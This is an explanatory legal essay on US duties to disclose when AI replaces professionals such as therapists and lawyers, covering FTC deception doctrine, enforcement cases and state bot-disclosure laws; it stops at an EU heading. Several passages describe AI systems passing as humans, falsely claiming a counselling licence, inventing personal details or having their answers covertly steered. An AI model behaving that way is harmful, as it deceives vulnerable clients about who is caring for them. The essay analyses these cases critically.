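# Legal duties to disclose when AI replaces a human professional

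## What it means for AI to replace a professional

Doctors, lawyers, therapists and accountants sell judgement that their clients cannot easily check. AI systems can now write the letters, answer the messages and make the phone calls that used to fill much of a professional's day, and clients do not always know when this happens. Substitution occurs when an AI system does work that the client expects a human professional to do.

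No general law in the United States requires businesses to disclose every use of AI. Whether someone must disclose it depends on consumer statutes, licensing rules, duties to clients and ordinary promises, most of which are older than AI.

It is hard to measure how often AI replaces professionals because the people using it this way keep quiet. A survey by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) found that 11.6% of practitioners had already used AI in their work, though not necessarily to write to clients. Some therapists have used ChatGPT and similar systems to answer emails and messages, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed by Al-Sibai in *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*. One complaint was that a therapist "was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT".

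### Work, belief and responsibility

Arguments about such cases tend to treat three separate questions as one: who does the work, what the person served believes, and who is responsible for the result. An experiment at Koko, an online service where users ask other users for emotional support, shows how the answers can differ. Gizmodo reported that helpers there could generate a reply with a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model and then edit, send or reject it. The test produced 30,000 AI-assisted messages in a few days, and a human made the final decision on each one. It is much less clear what the recipients believed. According to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, co-founder Rob Morris first wrote that once people learned where the messages came from, "it didn't work", and later denied that Koko had paired people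 with GPT-3 without their knowledge. The helpers were fellow users, so recipients had no therapist to hold responsible for a reply.

Using AI as a tool differs from handing the job over to it. *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), by the law professor Claudia Haupt, separates software that a professional consults from software that advises the patient directly. In the first arrangement, a doctor enters a patient's data into a program, which recommends treatment if the data cross a threshold from clinical guidelines. The doctor then decides whether to follow the recommendation. In the second, a machine-learning system advises the patient without a professional reviewing the advice. Haupt expected this arrangement to strain the existing rules most. A workable line, then, is that AI remains a tool as long as a professional uses their own judgement to decide what reaches the client.

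Human review ranges from careful to nominal, as when a therapist skims forty drafts in ten minutes. Haupt cites the writer Nicholas Carr, who reports that computer-aided detection helps weaker radiologists with easy cases but makes experts who rely on it more likely to miss certain cancers. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a stricter standard for review, based on how professionals deal with human consultants. A doctor who relies on a radiologist's reading has a duty to "cross-examine" it by exercising independent judgement, catching obvious errors and asking about anything ambiguous. A doctor who skips this and follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation shares the fault. The paper makes an exception where the system supplies false information and gives no indication of its sources, uncertainty or scope, because the professional then has no basis for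 questioning it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* sorts AI use in therapy by task into administrative support (scheduling, billing), supplementary support (client records, therapy notes) and therapeutic communication, which includes reassuring someone in distress as well as treating them. A licensed professional may use AI for the two kinds of support while keeping "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Sorting by task avoids having to measure how attentively a therapist read an AI draft. The categories can be hard to apply, though, because a client may ask to move an appointment and mention a panic attack in the same message.

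Replacing a professional with AI also makes it harder to assign responsibility, because the parties involved can blame one another. These are usually the developer that built the system, the deployer (the business or professional that put it to use) and the licensed individual, if there is one. Under the Utah Code, a business that breaks a consumer statute enforced by the state's consumer protection division cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue, however, in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that the rules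 on legal practice usually depend on the function performed, whatever the medium. If courts accepted OpenAI's argument and also let deployers blame the AI, a person who acted on bad advice might have nobody to hold accountable.

### A counselling clinic's message line

One invented case makes the differences easier to see. A counselling clinic lets clients write to it between appointments, and clients use the line for everything from rescheduling to bad nights. The clinic does not mention AI to anyone. It might run things in any of these ways:

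- (A) A therapist drafts replies with AI and reads each one before sending it.
- (B) AI writes and sends the replies, and a therapist checks a sample later.
- (C) AI answers alone and signs its messages "Anna". The messages make no mention of a licence.
- (D) AI answers alone, and its messages state that it is a licensed counsellor.
- (E) The clinic's AI agent phones a patient's insurer to argue that the insurer should pay for treatment, and the insurer's employee takes it for a member of the clinic's staff.

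A client could receive the same reply, word for word, in each of the first four versions. Versions A and B differ in how the work is done. In B, a message can reach a client in crisis before any human has seen it, and most messages may never be seen by one. Versions C and D involve the same work but give the client different beliefs about who is replying. A first name suggests a person, perhaps a receptionist or a volunteer, whereas a claimed licence leads the client to believe that a state authority has vouched for that person's training.

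In Version E, the person misled is an insurance employee rather than a patient. The caller is an AI agent, a system that acts for someone else, its principal, with little step-by-step human direction. Here the principal is the clinic. The employee expects the caller to be a colleague from another office and may not care whether the caller has a degree, so Version E fits the definition of substitution only loosely.

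Products close to version E are already on the market. SuperDial's *How to Automate Prior Authorization Calls with AI Voice Agents* (2026) advertises software that phones insurers to get the advance approval many treatments need. The company says a person can make 15 to 20 such calls a day and claims that its agents handle hundreds at once without staff. This is sales copy, and the calls it describes mostly involve collecting and recording information rather than arguing. Patients and doctors do use AI to argue in writing, though. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) reports on businesses and nonprofits whose AI tools help people fight denied claims while states try to curb insurers' own use of AI.

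### What a professional relationship adds to a sale

A sofa seller may pursue their own profit, and the buyer can try the sofa before paying. The law intervenes against lies and defects but otherwise leaves the two to bargain. A client who asks a lawyer whether to sign a settlement cannot test the answer this way, because they lack the knowledge they came for. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) bases the whole legal treatment of professional advice on this gap in knowledge. That treatment has several parts, each protecting the client at a different moment.

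A professional needs a licence before advising anyone, so the state checks their competence and clients, who are badly placed to judge it, don't have to. Once the relationship begins, the professional becomes a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another person's interests first. The law imposes this role where one party "is in a position to take advantage of the other party", according to the health-law scholar Mehlman, quoted in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). Unlike an ordinary seller, a fiduciary owes a duty of care, to act competently and diligently, and a duty of loyalty, to act in the client's interests.

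After a professional does bad work, a licensing authority can suspend them, and the client can sue for malpractice if the advice fell below the profession's standard and did harm. Escher and colleagues list the protections a lawyer's client has: tests of competence and character, duties of competence, loyalty, confidentiality and communication, attorney-client privilege, rules on holding clients' money, and remedies ranging from restitution to malpractice damages. None of these protections apply when a nonlawyer gives the advice. The client generally cannot even sue for malpractice, because there is no attorney-client relationship to create that duty.

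Their study also suggests what the loss looks like in practice. Four attorneys reviewed chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. They worried more about how the chatbots dealt with users than about invented case citations, which are lawyers' most common complaint about chatbots. The chatbots failed to ask for essential facts but still invited people to rely on their advice. At other times they drew out sensitive details that the advice did not need, leaving that information with a company that has no professional duty of confidentiality.

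The same literature also gives reasons to doubt this flattering picture of the professions. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers file complaints about unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious consumer injuries in a year. That is roughly what one would expect if licensing served partly to keep competitors out. Haupt also acknowledges criticism of licensing, and notes Robert Gatter's view that health care may need only something like consumer confidence where others speak of trust. On that view, a clinic differs less from a shop than the fiduciary language implies, but they still differ, since even a customer who is merely confident wants to know what that confidence is based on.

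Haupt's account also rests on a dated assumption. In 2019, Haupt stipulated that AI would not entirely replace human doctors "for now", so the professional in the relationship remained human. That assumption holds in version A. In versions C and D, there may be no human in the conversation to be loyal or careful. Haupt saw that discipline in particular would work badly there, because the threat of losing a licence makes a person behave but is unlikely to have that effect on a machine-learning system. Haupt proposed placing the obligations on the human who uses the AI, and considering a licence for the system itself where it advises without supervision.

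### Which laws apply, and who enforces them

Consumer protection law is the broadest source of duties to disclose. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC (2025) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, where "material" means likely to affect the person's choice. The commission can bring a case before its own administrative judge or in federal court. It has authority over companies only if they operate for their own or their members' profit, so a clinic run as a genuine charity may fall outside it. State attorneys general fill much of that gap. Every state has authorised its attorney general to sue over unfair or deceptive practices, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school text. Unlike a victim suing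 for common-law fraud, they don't have to prove that the business intended to deceive or that the customer relied on the deception. Private plaintiffs later gained broadly similar powers. Cases are usually brought against the deployer, because it deals with the customer, but they can also be brought against a developer that markets its own chatbot to the public.

Bot disclosure laws are newer statutes that require a business to tell people they are dealing with an automated system. The Maine Legislature (2025) put this duty on any person who uses a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, and a breach violates the state's general unfair-practices act. Under the Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business must answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether it is using AI, while people in regulated occupations, which require a state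 licence or certificate, have a separate duty to disclose. The Utah Legislature made the state's Division of Consumer Protection responsible for enforcement. These duties fall on deployers and licensed individuals far more than on the company that built the model.

States and their professional boards control licensing law. It covers licence holders who misuse their licence and people who claim a professional title or do a profession's work without a licence. Penalties for practising law without a licence include fines, orders to stop and sometimes jail. Whether a company can be an offender when its software does the work is a harder question, which legislatures have begun to settle by statute. Illinois's therapy act lets the state's professional regulator fine "any individual, corporation, or entity" up to $10,000 for each violation.

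The professional's duties to the client come from the relationship described above. They include the duty to obtain informed consent, which is a patient's agreement to care after receiving the information the law requires. The client can enforce these duties by suing, and a licensing board can enforce some of them through discipline. They bind the licensed professional first, and often the clinic as employer. They are hard to apply to developers, because a developer has usually never agreed to treat or advise the client.

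If a clinic's intake form promises messages from a licensed counsellor, a client who receives something else can sue for breach of contract without involving a regulator. The claim is against whoever made the promise. This is normally the clinic, because the developer's agreement is with the clinic and an employed therapist may have promised the client nothing personally. Many intake forms will not say who writes the messages, and the dispute is then about what both sides understood "counselling" to include when the client signed up.

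## When hiding the AI counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't mention AI, bots or professionals. The usual guide to what it forbids as deceptive is a letter the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented, but Ferguson (2024), an FTC commissioner who later became chairman, noted that the federal appeals courts have "by and large" adopted the letter's three-element test.

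### The three elements

The FTC must first find a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It doesn't have to prove intent or show that anyone was actually misled. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement or course of dealing, and if the meaning is still unclear, it needs outside evidence such as a survey or customer testimony.

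The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably would take the message. In its example, a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker doesn't have to correct them. Still, misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would take the message. It mentions terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. Clients who write to a counselling clinic in distress could well be such a group.

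The misleading claim or omission must also be material. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for implied claims the seller intended, and for information about health, safety or the central characteristics of a service. In other cases, it may require evidence, such as proof that people pay more for a product with the feature.

It also takes consumers' preferences as given and "need not determine whether that preference is objectively justified". A clinic could therefore prove that its AI writes kinder and more accurate replies than its therapists and still have no defence against a client who wanted a therapist. Likewise, a real difference between human and AI work is immaterial if clients would not act on it.

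### Half-truths and silence

A seller can mislead people without saying anything false. The FTC discusses this most fully in *International Harvester* (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984), a case about gasoline tractors. Hot fuel could shoot out of the tank when someone loosened the cap, and in one test it rose twenty feet. Harvester knew of the hazard for seventeen years before it warned its customers directly. Among about 1.3 million tractors, there were twelve documented accidents with significant burns, one of them fatal.

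The FTC used the case to explain when an omission deceives. The clearest example is a half-truth, such as advertisements for the tonic Geritol that said it relieved tiredness but left out that most tiredness has causes the tonic cannot treat. Silence can also deceive when the circumstances imply a claim. Someone who sells an abridged book without mentioning the abridgement implies that the book is complete. Buyers also assume certain things about a whole class of goods. The FTC gave the hypothetical example of an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles an hour, and said the seller would have to disclose that limit.

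When a seller says nothing about a subject and the circumstances give that silence no particular meaning, the FTC calls it a "pure omission." It does not treat a pure omission as deceptive, even if some buyers hold a false belief that the seller could have corrected. The FTC reasoned that buyers can be wrong about anything, from the sodium in canned beans to the canner's policy on trade with Chile, so a duty to correct every error would have no limit. It also reasoned that pure silence does not generally reflect a deliberate act, so it could not assume, as it does with a lie, that ordering a correction would leave consumers better off. It decided that Harvester's silence had implied nothing false, because a tractor with such a rare hazard was still reasonably fit for use.

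Harvester lost instead on unfairness, the other half of Section 5. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighs. An unfairness claim can reach a pure omission, but the FTC has to weigh costs and benefits, which it may skip in a deception case. The unfairness doctrine also limits most compulsory disclosures to whether the product is fit for its use and whether it has significant hidden safety hazards. The FTC issued no order because Harvester had by then mailed a proper warning to about 630,000 customers.

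Courts had already limited the FTC's power to make sellers add information. In *Alberty et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FTC could order a seller to add a statement only if it found that leaving the statement out was misleading, because of either what the advertisement claimed or what happens when people use the product.

Whether silence amounts to an implied claim therefore depends heavily on what buyers expect, and the FTC's letter cites two cases that came out differently. A car dealer, Peacock Buick, sold late-model used cars at close to list price without saying what they had been used for. The FTC found this misleading because buyers at that price would probably assume that the cars had not had hard use. In *Leonard Porter*, the FTC's lawyers argued that tourists in Alaska assumed unmarked souvenirs were handmade by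 Alaska Natives. The commission dismissed the case because nobody had shown that buyers believed this. It would not infer the belief just from looking at the goods, though it did not require elaborate proof. The case closely parallels undisclosed AI use, since the alleged mistake was about who had done the work.

### DoNotPay and Air AI

In the FTC's best-known case about AI and professional work, the seller openly advertised its product as a machine. DoNotPay charged about $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and lawsuits against anyone at the press of a button. Its website also credited the Los Angeles Times with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's platform for young writers.

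A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could give DoNotPay's chatbot only a short phrase about the incident, and received a half-page letter in return. DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and it had not employed or retained any attorneys to check their quality. The State Bar of California had opened an investigation in 2021, and DoNotPay's chief executive had promised the Bar to drop the "robot lawyer" claim, but the company kept using it.

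DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not claim that its service "operates like a human lawyer", or that it "performs a Professional Service like a professional in the relevant field", unless it has evidence that meets the standards of that field. The FTC defined professional services as work "traditionally performed by a natural person" that takes advanced learning or creative talent, such as psychological services. The order binds only DoNotPay, generally for twenty years, but a clinic that plans to advertise an AI counsellor as the equal of a human one should still expect the FTC to ask for the same kind of proof.

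None of this was punishment for hiding the AI. Customers knew they were buying software, but they were misled about how well it worked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, also asked for disclaimers about errors and a detailed explanation of how the AI operated. The FTC (2025) refused, describing the core deception as "overstating the legal capabilities of its online service".

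Two commissioners wrote separately to keep the case narrow. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, said that the agency was applying the same honesty rules it applies to every industry and had no power to regulate AI as such. He added that the agency does not enforce state licensing laws. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, hoped that AI would give people many services at lower cost, and said that the settlement was not advice to use expensive professionals.

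The case against Air AI follows the same pattern. The company sold coaching and business software to entrepreneurs, and claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives. In August 2025 the FTC sued, alleging that Air AI made false promises about earnings and refunds and that some buyers lost up to $250,000. The settlement the FTC announced in March 2026 included a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, of which the operators would pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. The charges all concerned what Air AI told the businesses that bought its product, and none concerned the callers who would have reached a machine.

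### Machines passed off as people, and the reverse

The FTC's closest precedents on concealment come from online dating. JDI Dating ran 18 websites where anyone could set up a free profile. According to the FTC, new users soon received messages of romantic interest that seemed to come from members living nearby, and had to buy a membership at $10 to $30 a month to reply. CBS News' *Dating sites must stop sending fake love notes* reported that the senders were "almost always" computer-generated profiles that JDI had created and called "Virtual Cupids".

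JDI had partly disclosed the fake profiles by marking them with a small "VC" logo, which the FTC called "darn near microscopic", but it explained the logo only on a page of terms and conditions. The ABA Journal reported that the company agreed to stop using fake profiles and to pay $616,165, without admitting wrongdoing.

The FTC's case against JDI shows that the agency can treat hidden automation as deception without any statute on bots. It is weaker authority against a business that merely keeps quiet, because JDI gave its programs photographs, hometowns and hobbies. Materiality was also easy to show, since someone who pays to meet a person gets nothing from a program, whereas a counselling client might get some of the help they wanted.

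Figures from Match, the owner of Match.com, suggest how strongly a seemingly human message can influence people to pay. Citing Match's own analysis, the FTC (2019) alleged that over about two years, consumers bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent message. Some of those people might have subscribed anyway, and the fraudulent messages came from scammers using the site. Match settled for $14 million in a deal that also covered its billing practices, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Secures $14 Million Settlement with Match Group Over Deceptive Subscription Practices*.

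A company can also deceive people by passing off human work as AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand. The case is criminal and concerns investors, but Section 5 would apply to customers in much the same way. If a client picks a clinic's AI chat because they don't want any person to read about their affair, and a staff member secretly writes the replies, the client's preference counts just as much as another client's wish for a human.

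### The clinic's message line

Version D of the clinic, where AI answers alone and its messages falsely state that it is a licensed counsellor, is the easiest to judge. The FTC would presume that the claim is material because it is express and concerns health care. The claim would be deceptive whether the clinic told the AI to make it or the AI invented it, because deception does not require intent.

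In version C, the AI signs its messages "Anna" and claims no licence. A counselling client could reasonably believe that a person wrote them, because the client is writing between sessions with a human therapist and gets a conversational answer signed with a person's name. The clinic could point out that many companies give their chatbots first names and that few people mistake a bank's "Anna" for a clerk, but one reasonable reading that misleads the client is enough for the FTC.

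Whether hiding the AI is material depends on the message. Hardly any client would have acted differently on learning that Anna was software if Anna had only rescheduled an appointment, but many would have if Anna had answered a message about a panic attack. Clients send both kinds of message on the same line, so a clinic that wants to be safe has to disclose the AI for the whole line.

Showing that Anna's advice was sound would not help the clinic either. In a 1965 case about Colgate-Palmolive's television advertising, the US Supreme Court held that it was materially deceptive to make viewers think they were watching an actual test when the advertiser was using an undisclosed mock-up. The Court treated the false impression about how the proof was produced as a deception in itself. A clinic that lets clients believe a person is answering creates a similar false impression about how it produces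 its care.

Version B, where a therapist only checks a sample of the AI's replies later, is the hard case. The clinic would rely on the Alaskan souvenirs case and argue that nobody has shown what its clients assumed. The FTC's best answer is that the clinic has probably not been silent. It advertises counselling, and its website may show photographs of its therapists. If it bills the messages at a therapist's rate, the price implies that a therapist wrote them, much as price carried an implication about Peacock Buick's cars. And if the clinic tells clients that therapists "oversee" the line, it has told a half-truth, because many clients would think this means a therapist reads each reply before it is sent.

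If the clinic had said nothing relevant, the FTC would need evidence of what clients expected. A modest survey might be enough, and today it would probably favour the FTC. The patients who complained to reporters about therapists using ChatGPT had clearly not expected it, although people who complain are not a representative sample. But if most clients came to assume that a machine drafts their clinic's messages, staying silent about it would no longer mislead them. An unusual practice is therefore easier to challenge under deception law than a common and well-known one.

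If a deception claim failed, the FTC could argue unfairness instead. In version B, a client in crisis may write at night and get an answer that no human has seen. The client cannot avoid a risk they don't know about, and a one-line notice would cost the clinic almost nothing. The claim would be weakest on injury, because the FTC would need to show actual harm or a serious risk to health and safety. It would struggle to do that for clients who received decent advice and were merely angry to learn that it came from an AI.

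The FTC would have its weakest deception case against Version A, because a therapist reads every reply before sending it. The therapist has adopted the words, so a client who believes their therapist answered is roughly right.

In any of these versions, the clinic could avoid deception by telling clients about the AI in a way they notice. According to the FTC, fine print is often not enough to correct a misleading impression. A seller whose first contact with a buyer is deceptive may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A sentence on page nine of an intake form would therefore do little to inform a client who has been writing to Anna for a month, but a short notice at the top of the message thread would probably be enough.

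### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI systems whose makers secretly steer their answers. This was a shift from the agency's earlier AI initiatives, which had largely concerned claims about what AI could do (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026).

In the FTC's view, AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give users the best answer that technology and resources allow. A company that trains its system to pursue some other aim without disclosing it may therefore be deceiving users. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes an exception for hallucinations,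 the false statements that AI systems produce because of technical limits. These would not in themselves violate Section 5, though a company could still break the law by misstating how often they occur.

A company can avoid liability by telling users about its aims, but the FTC requires the disclosure to make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect" (quoted in Compliance Alliance, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The disclosure must also be prominent and persistent enough to change what users believe. According to Arnold & Porter, a notice in the terms of service may fail, and so may a single announcement that later marketing drowns out.

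The FTC adds that obeying a state law does not excuse undisclosed steering. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which exposes companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes. The agency fears that a developer will skew its system's answers to reduce that risk. It argues that federal law displaces such a statute "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". An executive order had directed the FTC to address the question.

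Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and that buried disclaimers are inadequate, but objects that the FTC has assumed the implied promise instead of proving it. He considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" to be puffery that ordinary people don't take literally. The FTC also relies on a report that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance, but not what people believe about a system's training.

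Sayyed also argues that the FTC applies the principle selectively. A hidden safety rule that makes a chatbot refuse a request steers users away from their aim just as a hidden equity goal does, yet the FTC exempts some refusals and condemns the equity goal. Sayyed sees no conflict between state and federal law, because a company can follow Colorado's statute and tell its users so. Courts decide whether such laws conflict, so a nonbinding policy statement cannot settle the question.

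Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), they argue that a language model has no neutral version from which to measure distortion, because developers make value judgements throughout its training. They compare the plan to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial line or print a permanent disclaimer. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center argues against the idea that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

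The objections about evidence seem the strongest, because they are based on the FTC's own 1983 test. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on August 31, 2026.

The proposal would not require a business to disclose that a machine is answering. It concerns the aims of a system that users already know to be AI. It could still apply to a clinic that tuned its chatbot to push clients towards extra paid sessions without telling them. Its reasoning would also support a case against concealing the AI. If a slogan about a "thinking partner" can carry an implied promise, then a clinic that advertises counselling has surely made a more definite one. Sayyed's main objection, that the FTC should confine itself to facts it can verify, would be weaker in such a case because the FTC can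 verify whether a therapist wrote a message.

### State deceptive-practices laws

A state attorney general could make most of these arguments under the state's own statute. Many state courts look to the FTC's precedents when they interpret these statutes, so versions C and D would be at legal risk under them as well, perhaps even if a charity ran the clinic.

Legislatures can also make it unnecessary to argue about silence. Under Maine's chatbot law, the attorney general does not have to decide whether a business made an implied claim or merely said nothing.

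State enforcement looks much like federal enforcement. In September 2024 Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff, over its claims about how rarely the software made errors. The hospitals knew they were buying AI, so this was another case of overclaiming. Cases in which an attorney general pursued a professional practice simply for not disclosing its use of AI are much harder to find. One reason may be that a client who never learns that a machine wrote the messages has nothing to report.

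## Laws that require a bot to say it is a bot

A regulator who brings a deception case over an undisclosed bot has to show what customers assumed. Bot disclosure laws remove some of that burden by requiring a notice whenever specified facts are present. Most disputes are then about which facts trigger the requirement. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that differ in which commercial settings they cover and in when and how the notice must appear. The same messages from a clinic can therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another.

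### Intent to deceive: California

California's law took effect in July 2019 and was the first of its kind in a US state, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" only if the user is also acting "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication" and trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable.

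The law's main weakness is that it requires deception about the content of a message as well as about the bot's identity. Suppose a shoe shop's bot calls itself Mike and gives accurate advice about sizes. The shop has hidden that Mike is a bot, but it has told customers the truth about the shoes. A prosecutor could argue that "I'm Mike" is part of the content too. A court might accept that, but the phrase about content would then add almost nothing to the phrase about identity. Schwartz (2019), a lawyer, saw "a number of significant limitations" in the new law and expected it to leave public-service bots largely unaffected because they don't try to sell anything or win votes.

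Intent is also hard to prove because the business usually holds the evidence. An instruction to the bot never to admit that it is an AI would be strong evidence. A shop that only gave its bot a friendly name leaves much less to find, and it can say that it wanted to sound welcoming. Generative AI makes proof harder, because a language model can produce false claims about a colleague, a childhood or a licence that nobody at the business planned. Utah, as described earlier, stops a business from blaming the AI for an unlawful statement. But if an offence requires intent, a business without that intent hasn't committed it.

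The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

### The type of transaction: New Jersey

New Jersey's bill began with nearly the same wording as California's. In November 2019, a Senate committee struck out the language on intent, according to the New Jersey Legislature's marked-up copy of the bill (2020). The committee instead required anyone who uses an online bot for the "sale or advertisement of any merchandise or real estate", or for election appeals, to disclose it at the outset. It also deleted a provision limiting the law to platforms with at least ten million monthly US visitors. The summary at the end of the bill still describes a ban on using bots to deceive people.

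As a result, a New Jersey prosecutor does not need to show why the business failed to disclose its bot. The question becomes whether the business was selling merchandise. In ordinary English a counselling session isn't merchandise, and New Jersey's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* does not define the word. However, the state's older Consumer Fraud Act uses the same phrase about the sale or advertisement of merchandise and defines merchandise to include services, according to an opinion published by the New Jersey Courts. A court could reasonably borrow that definition. The bot act would then cover a clinic whose bot sells a first appointment, and perhaps one whose bot answers existing clients between paid sessions.

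The act's definitions of "bot" and "online" also limit its reach. A bot is an online account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come directly from a live person, so an account may not qualify if a therapist writes every third reply. "Online" refers to public-facing sites and applications, and a clinic could argue that a password-protected client portal is not public-facing. A bot that works only by telephone seems to fall outside the act.

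New Jersey may go further, since its legislators introduced five more AI bills in March 2026. The National Law Review reported that the bills covered consumer interactions and licensed professions, among other subjects.

### The likelihood of misleading: Maine

Maine's 2025 act requires disclosure when a chatbot "may mislead or deceive" a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The act covers both spoken and written conversation, and the Maine Legislature added "any other computer technology" to include tools that might not count as chatbots.

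Maine's test is close to the FTC's deception test but doesn't require materiality, so the state's attorney general could act even over a bot that only reschedules appointments. Maine's "may mislead" also looks like a lower bar than the FTC's "likely to mislead".

The act still depends on what people believe, so it requires no notice from a chatbot that nobody could mistake for a person. It will also cover fewer chatbots if customers come to expect machines. A business that isn't sure whether its customers will think they are talking to a person can easily avoid the question by posting a notice anyway. Prompting such notices may be the act's main practical effect.

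### A direct question or a high-risk exchange: Utah

Utah's general rule requires a business to disclose its AI only when a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether a human or a machine is answering. "Am I talking to a person?" would surely count, but an indirect question such as "Do you ever sleep?" probably would not, even if the customer suspected they were talking to a machine.

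A stricter rule applies to individuals who provide services in a regulated occupation. They must "prominently disclose" the AI, without being asked, when a client has what the Utah Code calls a high-risk interaction with it. This covers the collection of health, financial or biometric data, and personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision, including medical, legal and mental health advice. They must give the notice in writing before a written exchange or aloud at the start of a spoken one.

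The Utah Code (2024) originally required the notice whenever a person interacted with generative AI while receiving regulated services, but the 2025 legislature narrowed this to high-risk interactions. A nail salon's chatbot can now discuss colours without disclosing that it is AI, while a therapist's chatbot usually still has to disclose it.

The statute leaves some gaps. It defines generative AI as working "with limited or no human oversight", so a reply that a therapist carefully edits falls outside the rule. The stricter rule covers regulated occupations, meaning those that Utah's Department of Commerce regulates. The state's supreme court regulates lawyers, so this rule seems to miss law firms even though legal advice is on the high-risk list. The duty also falls on an individual, so a company that runs a chatbot with no licensed person behind it could argue that nobody owed the client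 a notice, and that argument gets stronger as the company replaces more of its professionals.

### Consequential decisions: Colorado

Colorado has moved furthest from requiring bots to identify themselves. In May 2026 its governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act. According to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, the new law dropped the general duty to tell people they are interacting with AI.

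Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces output to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about a person, according to the definition quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Its duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The fields covered include employment, insurance, lending and health care, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The 2024 act covered legal services, but the new law does not. In health care, a consequential decision may concern the provision of a service or a consumer's access to it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

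A person who receives an adverse decision must get a plain-language explanation of it, including the technology's role, within 30 days. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the notice must explain how to request more information, such as the system's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used.

The statute that replaced the Colorado AI Act protects a different interest from the laws above. If a clinic's AI refuses someone an urgent appointment, that person may be entitled to learn how the AI influenced the decision. The statute hardly applies to an AI that chats with someone all night under the name Anna but decides nothing. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

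### Any interaction, unless the AI is obvious: the EU

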